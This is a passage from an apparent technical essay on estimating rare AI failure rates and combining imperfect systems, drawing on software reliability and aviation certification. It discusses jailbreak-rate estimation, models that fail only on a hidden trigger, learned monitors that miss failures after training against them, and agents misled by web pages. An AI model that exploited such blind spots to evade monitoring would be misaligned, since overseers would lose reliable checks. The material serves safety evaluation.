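On GPT-2 Small, an old model with 120 million weights, 128 draws after training typically put 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability for events between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 50-token outputs and events between one in ten million and one in 100 million, bringing 95% within a factor of ten took about 1,100 draws, compared with about 92 million for counting. Even including the time spent training the copy, the method used about 950 times less computing time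 than counting would.

Errors were larger on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion weights, and the savings were smaller for complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, which happened about four times in a million, the saving in computing time was only elevenfold. For combinations of words more common than about one in 10,000, training the copy took more computation than counting. Real failures are usually more complicated than three words, and their true rates can rarely be calculated independently. Angell and others, whose work Yang and colleagues discuss, tested a related method on harmful answers that occurred around once in 10,000, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting.

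### Using safety training to amplify failures

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, is the most directly relevant to failures that training has made rare. It also concerns random outputs from a fixed prompt, but it gets its altered distribution by taking the change that safety training made to the probability of each possible next token and applying it in reverse.

Let M be the model before the safety training and N the model after it. For each possible next token u, the altered model uses

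log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go beyond it. Suppose the odds of a bad token against a good one were 1 to 100 before training and 1 to 1,000 after it. They become 1 to 10 at α = 1 and even at α = 2.

The main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand outputs from each version of the model usually contained no failures, so the samples were too small to show whether training had helped.

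ALE first searches for a good value of α. If α is too small, there are no failures to count, and if it is too large, nearly every output fails and the failure rate can hardly rise further. In between, the logarithm of the failure rate often rises almost linearly with α. ALE finds this region by measuring how far the altered model's outputs depart from the earlier model's, without anyone having to judge them. In the example, this gave α = 4.5.

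The second step is to generate 1,024 outputs at this setting and judge them. In the example, 124 failed, or 12.1%. The token probabilities of those failed outputs also show how fast the failure rate changes with α. If s is the slope of the logarithm, the estimate at another setting β is

p(β) = p(α) · e^((β − α)s)

The trained model is at β = −1, which is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5, for instance, its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about three in 100,000. If the slope were 10% steeper, the estimate would be less than half that, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate over this distance.

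Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three of the count. Each batch of judged outputs replaced up to hundreds of thousands that direct counting would have needed, although the search for α also required a few thousand outputs that nobody had to judge.

Importance sampling on the same batches worked well for short expressions, which can fail in only one way. For longer programs, its accuracy depended on whether the altered model failed in the same ways as the real one. Five of the twelve results for these programs show this pattern.

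| Counted failure rate | Share of counted failures whose program the altered model also wrote | ALE's extrapolation ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low in the first row and 11 times too high in the second, though the direct count for the second row rests on only five failures. A developer could not tell from the estimates alone which rows to distrust, because calculating the second column requires the direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

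ALE assumes that the line stays straight all the way back to the trained model, and its estimates in the third and fourth rows are off by factors of eight and five. It also needs the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, and a failure that the training changed. If safety training left a failure untouched, reversing that training would not make the failure more common. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

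### Jailbreaks among many users

SCARCE, a method from Wang and colleagues, is meant to estimate the failure rate over a whole population of users, a small share η of whom are attackers. A failure here is a jailbreak, in which an attacker gets a model to give an answer that its safety training should prevent.

The method passes each answer through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether text is unsafe, and turns its activations into a score. Multilevel splitting then estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold. Since a high score is not the same as a jailbreak, a correction follows:

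P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score highly. If one answer in 1,000 scores highly and precision is one half, then one answer in 2,000 is a high-scoring jailbreak. If recall is one quarter, the overall jailbreak rate is four times that, or two in 1,000.

The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Wang and colleagues calculated these rates rather than counting rare events. They measured how often attacks succeeded, which was 5% to 25% of the time, and multiplied the result by an assumed share of attackers. With one attacker per thousand users, a 10% success rate becomes one in 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reproduce this calculation, not that it can find an unknown failure with such a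 low rate.

The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the precision and recall measured on one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.93% after they measured both again on the new style, which a developer cannot do for an attack they have not yet seen. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, SCARCE's estimates were much closer to direct counts than those from standard splitting, but the failure rate there averaged 0.4%, high enough for failures to be counted directly.

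### The worst case among many uses

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses the different question of how bad the worst query will be once a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. As Parulekar and Liu explain, the method estimates an elicitation probability for each test query, q(x) in the formula above, which is how often the query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly. The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, to predict how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

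Suppose the largest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If it keeps growing tenfold for every hundredfold increase in queries, it will reach one in 1,000 among 100 million. Developers could therefore foresee problems at scale from a small test in which the model never misbehaved. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts against larger sets of queries and found that the forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

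The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. It can capture a gradual progression from harmless queries to much riskier ones. But a model that fails only on a special trigger may show no such progression. Its elicitation probabilities would be close to 0 for every query until the trigger appeared, and close to 1 for the trigger.

### Guaranteed bounds

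All these methods can underestimate the failure rate without warning. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the probability of harm that is certain to hold for a given prompt and definition of harm. The method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The model supplies the exact probability of each branch, and the product of these along a path is the probability of that answer. The method searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of harm is at least this sum, however many harmful answers the search misses, although missing more of them makes the bound less useful.

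In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At one setting, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about six in ten million, while ordinary sampling with the same amount of compute found no harmful answers.

A claim of safety requires an upper bound, however, and the search cannot provide a useful one because there are far too many remaining answers to check that almost all are harmless. Even GPT-2 Small can produce about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound from ordinary sampling, using the same reasoning as the rule of three. In the test above, this bound was 4.9% with 95% confidence, more than 80,000 times the lower bound.

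SCARCE also comes with a guarantee. If certain assumptions about its sampling hold, there is at least a 95% chance that the true failure rate is no less than a twentieth of its estimate. Like the previous guarantee, this one sets only a lower limit on the rate, so it can show that a failure remains but not that it is rare enough.

### Failures and inputs outside the estimate

These methods let developers check some claims about training that they could not check by testing alone. A developer who knows which failure to look for, and on which prompts, can estimate from about a thousand judged outputs whether training cut the failure's rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Even if these estimates are off by a factor of three, they are useful for comparing training methods or deciding which failure to work on next. They are weaker support for releasing a system whose failure would be a disaster,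 because the largest errors are hard to detect and can make the failure look rarer than it is.

Every estimate also depends on how accurately the judge identifies failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will report about a hundred false failures for each real one. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by using failures that a program can recognise with certainty, such as the presence of a word or an insecure comparison, but no such test exists for deception or sabotage.

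The choice of inputs matters even more. In the conditional misalignment experiments, a perfect estimate of the failure rate on the standard questions would have missed the far more common failures triggered by the Python cue, because those questions did not include it.

Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to everything the model might encounter, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output over the whole distribution. In principle, this would cover triggers that nobody had thought of. But if the trigger were one particular sequence of ten tokens, and every sequence were equally likely, its probability for a model with GPT-2's vocabulary would be about one in 10⁴⁷. Nobody has checked these estimation methods at rates below about one in 10⁹.

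## Whether several imperfect systems together reach a low rate

Testers can often show that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands, but seldom that it fails less than once in a million. Engineers have long hoped to reach the lower rate by combining systems. If two systems each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability

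0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Testing the two systems separately would take 3,000 failure-free demands each, against three million for a direct test of the pair.

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either system can make the plant safe, for example by shutting down a reactor, so the pair fails only if both do. A flight computer has to keep working, so engineers may use three versions that vote. If each version fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability that a majority fails is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Duplicate hardware is common in aviation and nuclear plants. Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure is catastrophic, and nuclear risk models include causes that disable several parts at once.

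Copies of one program share all its faults, so redundant software needs versions that differ. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from the same specification. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three voting versions that each fail once in a million inputs and receive one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. Without assuming independence, its chance of failing within an hour could be as high as about 1%.

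### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million further inputs. The researchers counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

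Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 expected if versions with these failure rates failed independently. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with two expected.

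Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these.

Algirdas Avizienis, an early advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment used a small problem, inadequate testing and casual programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. A later UCLA study had found few identical faults but did not test whether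 failures coincided, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. The strongest part of the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led group, including one of the critics, studied 20 programs written by methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

The same data show that combining versions helps. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in a million inputs, and a voting group of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average improvement does not guarantee that a particular system will improve.

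### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain coincident failures by supposing that some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on demand x if a randomly chosen team writes it. When two teams work entirely separately, both versions fail on that demand with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the demands in use gives

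E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a typical version, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty differs between demands. The failures are independent only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise, a failure of one version suggests that the demand is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 0.2% of demands are hard, and each version independently fails on half of these and on no others. A single version then fails with probability 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, and both fail with probability 0.002 × 0.5² = 0.0005. The pair fails once in 2,000 demands, so the second version only halves the failure rate. If failures were independent across all demands, the pair would fail once in a million. Other distributions of difficulty give the same rate for one version but very different rates for two.

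| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard demand | Failure rate of one version | Rate at which both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the third case, voting would not help. At least two of the three versions would fail together on half of the hard demands, so the group would fail as often as a single version. If each version failed on 60% of the hard demands, the group would fail more often than a single version.

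Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, five voting versions failed about 100 times less often than one version, but they would have failed more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent.

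A developer can rarely use the formula to predict a system's failure rate, because estimating θ(x) requires many versions of the same program. Testing also helps little when failures are very rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would, if independent, fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

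### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the chance that both versions fail is

E[θ_A · θ_B] = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two deliberately different versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

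Suppose 0.2% of demands are still hard for each method, but only a tenth of these are hard for both. Two versions, one from each method, then fail together with probability 0.0002 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00005, a tenth as often as two versions made by the same method. If no demand were hard for both methods, the two versions would never fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They did expect a one-out-of-two system to be more reliable with two different methods than with one method used twice, provided that the methods were equally reliable. A second method that was much less reliable could do more harm than good, and the advantage might not hold for voting systems. Airbus has used separately written software in its flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted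 the communication between software and systems engineers that helps them find errors in the requirements.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using these models to write many programs from one specification. Developers can also ask several models the same question and compare the answers. How much the comparison helps depends on whether the answers come from copies of one model, related models or models made by different companies.

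Two copies of one model share the same q(x), so the average probability that both fail is E[q²], which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with q in place of θ. If the model always fails on some inputs and never on the rest, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did in the chemicals experiment, q² equals q and adding a second copy does not reduce failures. Copies help more when failures depend on chance. If a model fails in 10% of its answers to a prompt, a majority of three answers fails 2.8% of the time.

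Retrying with a slightly altered input can also help. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with the Knight and Leveson programs in which the retry failed with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Choosing models from different developers lowered it only slightly. Across 15 models and a mixture of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.528 for models from the same developer and 0.459 for models from different developers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

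For two models that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ means that both fail with probability

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If the correlations from the first set of tests also held for models that each fail with probability 0.001, two models from one developer would both fail with probability 0.00053, and two from different developers with probability 0.00046. In either case, adding a second model would only about halve the failure rate.

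*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, combining them may therefore remove a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Adding many more models does not solve the problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. No way of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all 67 would have been expected to fail together on only 2.3% of the problems. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

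In forecasting, the correlations are even stronger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical figures it cites for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, come from earlier research.

Models that fail together also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

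Such agreement weakens a common safeguard, which is to compare two systems and stop if they disagree. Swedish railways used this safeguard in Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs gave different results. If two models give the same wrong answer in 87% of the cases where both fail, comparing them catches only about one in eight of those cases.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count. The correlation could be higher or lower for dangerous failures that occur once in a million uses.

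### A simple backup that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a complex system paired with one simple enough to have no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

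For A, the argument uses the probability of failure on demand, p_A. For B, it uses the probability that the system is imperfect, p_B, meaning that B would fail on some demand if it ran for long enough. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most

p_A × p_B

Both systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the probability that both fail is at most the probability that A fails times the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying these is valid because whether B contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would not be, since a failure of A suggests that the current demand is hard and that B is more likely to fail on it too.

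With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Showing this by testing the pair would take 300,000 demands without a failure. However, the limit is an average over a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands.

The assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, and one mistaken belief can make both estimates too low. Suppose the assessor thinks p_A and p_B are equally likely to be 0.0019 and 0.019, respectively, or 0.0001 and 0.001. Their averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of their products is about 0.000018, nearly twice the earlier limit. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that the two estimates can be independent when they come from different kinds of evidence. In their example, engineers measure how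 quickly A's software runs and prove mathematically that B's always meets its deadlines. Even then, both systems would fail if the engineers had set the deadlines too late.

Claims of perfection are also limited to simple systems. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software but never certain. Perfection here means only that the software never fails in a particular operating environment, so a change of use can invalidate the claim.

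Two systems can also fail together because they receive the same wrong data. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering out false sensor readings. The aircraft had no differently built backup for that part of the software. A backup that can act alone also causes more needless shutdowns.

### Catching the failures of a learned system

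A large neural network is too complex to serve as B, but it can serve as A, and with a suitable B it may not need a very low failure rate. Suppose a learned controller for a drug pump orders an overdose once in 1,000 demands, and a simple circuit caps the dose. If there is a 1% chance that the circuit has a fault, the probability that an overdose reaches the patient is at most one in 100,000 per demand. The cap does not prevent doses that are too low, or doses below the cap that are still too high for a particular patient.

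Simple rules can also limit the size of a payment or stop an AI agent from deleting a database. No comparably simple rule detects deception or bad medical advice, so developers often use another learned model as a monitor. Both systems are then imperfect, and the probability of an undetected failure is

P(A fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that A fails)

A monitor might catch 99% of the failures in a standard test but only half of those that system A produces. If A fails once in 1,000 uses, undetected failures then occur once in 2,000 uses instead of once in 100,000. Training against the monitor can create this gap if it leaves mainly the failures that the monitor misses, as in Hochberg's model.

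To measure how often the monitor misses A's failures, the developer needs examples of them. By the rule of three, the monitor must catch all 300 of 300 failures to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If A fails once per 1,000 uses, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 uses. Testing the whole system directly would take about as many uses, all without a failure, to support the same claim that it fails less than once per 100,000 uses.

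Adding a monitor therefore reduces testing only if the developer can obtain typical failures more quickly, for example by using an earlier version of the model or by provoking them. These failures must resemble the ones that still occur in use, and they may not. When researchers altered Qwen3-8B to write insecure code more often, the altered model sometimes failed in completely different ways from the original.

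A developer who knows what triggers A's failures can build a monitor that works especially well on those triggers, which could make Littlewood and Miller's covariance negative. The developer also needs to know where the monitor fails. If an agent is misled by a false statement on a web page, a monitor that reads the same page may be misled too.

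## How aviation certifies catastrophic failures as extremely improbable

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that failures likely to kill them are not expected on any aircraft of that type for as long as the type is in service. Testing alone cannot show this, because demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Regulators instead accept an argument based on the aircraft's design, the measured failure rates of its parts, and strict control over how engineers develop its software.

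### Severity and allowed probability

In the United States, this argument has to satisfy section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) numbered AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They call each harmful outcome a failure condition, whatever faults cause it, and worse outcomes have to be rarer.

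| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
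| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA defines "extremely improbable" both numerically and as a condition that nobody expects to occur in the total life of all aircraft of the type. The two definitions agree well for a moderately successful aircraft. A thousand aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each accumulate 60 million hours, so a condition with a rate of one per billion flight hours has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. With 5,000 aircraft the chance is 26%, so the definitions agree less well.

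Component failure data are seldom precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

The FAA is stricter about averaging. If a failure matters only during landing, it must meet the limit for landings, and the manufacturer may not average the risk over hours of cruising. The calculation normally assumes that the aircraft will encounter the weather it is built to fly in. A manufacturer that wants to treat some other condition, such as a strong gust, as rare needs sound data on how often it occurs. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre supplied many of the accepted figures, including one cargo fire in 25 million flights. Where no accepted figure exists, the manufacturer must justify any probability below 1.

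Under this approach, the developer of the model that fails on a single hidden trigger could count the trigger's rarity in the model's favor only after identifying the trigger and measuring how often it occurs.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It wanted Concorde to do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together could occur at most once in ten million hours. Checking that total for every possible combination was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

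(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of a hundred failure conditions was assumed for convenience. If an aircraft had a thousand, all at the limit, they would together cause one severe accident per million flight hours, the rate the authority had originally attributed to all causes. Many real conditions may be far below the limit, but the limit keeps the total risk low only if engineers also keep the number of conditions small.

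The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe. It stresses that the values are not targets for the accident rate and that manufacturers should never apply them without engineering judgement. Half a century of safe flying therefore supports the whole approach, not just the number.

### Failures that engineers must assume

An older rule matters more than the numerical limit. It requires designers to assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. A bolt that breaks once in a trillion hours would easily meet the numerical limit, but if its loss would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer normally has to add a second load path or otherwise contain the damage. The British authority applied the same rule to Concorde and never meant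 the one-in-a-billion allowance to cover single failures.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The loss of two hydraulic lines that run through the same bay counts as one failure if a small fire there could cut both, and so does the failure of two computers that rely on one faulty sensor. To find such common causes, engineers inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, trace the effects of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Because the manufacturer must show independence, Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together would count against a manufacturer that simply assumed its own programs did not.

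The rule has exceptions. Separate regulations cover some failures, such as fragments thrown out by a broken engine. The FAA also allows engineers to disregard a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree could not realistically happen, but they must argue this from the physics of the part, not from probability.

Experience in service can also overrule the calculation. According to the circular's appendix on the history of these methods, a calculated rate of one in a billion does not show compliance if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The calculated rate depends on its assumptions. If an event expected once in a billion hours does occur, a wrong assumption is a much more likely explanation than chance, although a single occurrence is compatible with a very low rate.

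### How architecture produces a low rate

A fault tree shows how engineers can get a failure probability of one in a billion from ordinary parts. It starts from the catastrophic condition and works down to the failures that could cause it. If all the failures on a branch must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. If any one of them is enough, their probabilities add, as long as they are small.

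Take a computer that moves a control surface, where one wrong command could make the aircraft uncontrollable. A separate monitor checks each command and disconnects the computer if it finds an error. The computer issues a wrong command once in a million hours. The monitor breaks once in 100,000 hours, but nobody notices, because it has nothing to do while the computer works. Engineers call such an unnoticed failure latent. If mechanics test the monitor every 100 hours, the chance that it is broken is at most about 100/100,000, or one in 1,000. The catastrophe requires both failures, so its rate per flight hour is

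0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

Neither part is exceptionally reliable, and a manufacturer can measure both failure rates on parts already in service. The rest of the improvement comes from how the parts are arranged and from testing the monitor regularly. If mechanics tested the monitor only every 1,000 hours, the result would be ten times too high.

The design would not be acceptable if the computer and monitor shared a power supply. If the supply failed once in ten million hours, and each failure made the computer err and disabled the monitor, it would add 0.0000001 per hour to the rate of catastrophic failures, a hundred times the limit. The FAA would also reject the design however reliable the supply was, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

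Limiting only the product can allow a design in which an aircraft with a broken monitor is a single failure away from disaster, because the average over the whole fleet doesn't show the higher risk to that aircraft. Until recently, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying such a design. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, now limits each factor as well as the product. Manufacturers must remove important latent failures where practical. When a catastrophe needs only two failures and one may stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than one in 1,000. If it is present, the remaining failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

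The circular's own example, a system with seven dangerous combinations of failures, shows the effect. On flights of 2.5 hours, the combinations add up to about 2.2 catastrophes per billion flights, or 0.9 per billion flight hours, which is within the limit. Two weaknesses would still prevent approval. One part has a four in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed. Elsewhere, once a latent failure is present, a catastrophe requires only the failure of one more part, which fails on average once every 50,000 hours.

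### Why software gets no failure rate

The fault tree counts random hardware failures. The FAA relies on development assurance for systematic failures, such as those caused by a mistake in the monitor's software. Development assurance is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code.

The amount of work required depends on how much harm a software error could do. Software gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety. The industry standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers write requirements, derive the design and code from them, and keep records that link each piece of code to the requirement it implements. They also write tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code,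 a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody asked for. At level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

None of this produces a probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard's warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from features of the code or the development process, because the available models "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

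Careful work presumably makes errors rarer, but nobody has shown that level A brings their rate below one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini made this criticism in 1993 and judged that certification on this basis provided far less assurance than was needed.

Daniels and Tudor answer with the service record. By 2021 there were about 27,000 commercial jets in service, and in nearly thirty years no investigation had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to certified software failing to meet its requirements. This is strong evidence. If the aircraft concerned had flown a billion hours in total, the rule of three would put the rate of such losses below three per billion hours. But that figure averages over many programs, most of them from experienced companies building on earlier designs, and it was available only after the aircraft had flown. It is better evidence that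 past certification worked than that the next program will achieve the same rate, especially if engineers develop that program in a new way.

The record also leaves out software that met its requirements when those requirements were unsafe. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway partly because its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheel struts registered weight. In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers back. The requirements did not allow reverse thrust on either engine in that situation. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the weak link. Flawed requirements are as dangerous to passengers as flawed code, so any failure rate that describes passengers' risk should include both.

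European regulators have been less willing to rely on the development process alone. Daniels and Tudor report from a meeting that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. They dispute EASA's reasons for favouring separately written software. The draft document behind that position was never formally issued.

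### One upset and thousands of aircraft

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where more than a dozen people went to hospital. Airbus traced the probable cause to the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. With one version of its software, intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the computer needed.

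Airbus warned operators on 28 November, and EASA ordered airlines to correct the affected aircraft before their next normal flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half of the A320 family then in service. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to restore, but some needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed correction.

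A failure rate would have been a poor basis for this decision. The A320 family flies tens of millions of hours a year, so one upset without deaths could seem to fall within the limit for a hazardous condition. EASA was concerned that, at worst, the same fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure, which had not happened on the JetBlue flight. The diagnosis made this more severe outcome foreseeable and showed which aircraft were at risk and how to fix them quickly.

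EASA issued its order before the cause was certain, describing the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. When a plausible cause is easy to remove and the possible harm is severe, it makes sense to remove it first and finish the investigation afterwards.

### The risk estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

Regulators decided differently after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The sensor failed, and the software, as Daniels and Tudor note, followed its requirements and applied full nose-down trim.

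One faulty sensor had started the sequence, but the single-failure rule had not prevented the design because it applies only to conditions that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as less severe because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it quickly. This misjudgement removed the requirement for a second sensor before anyone calculated a probability.

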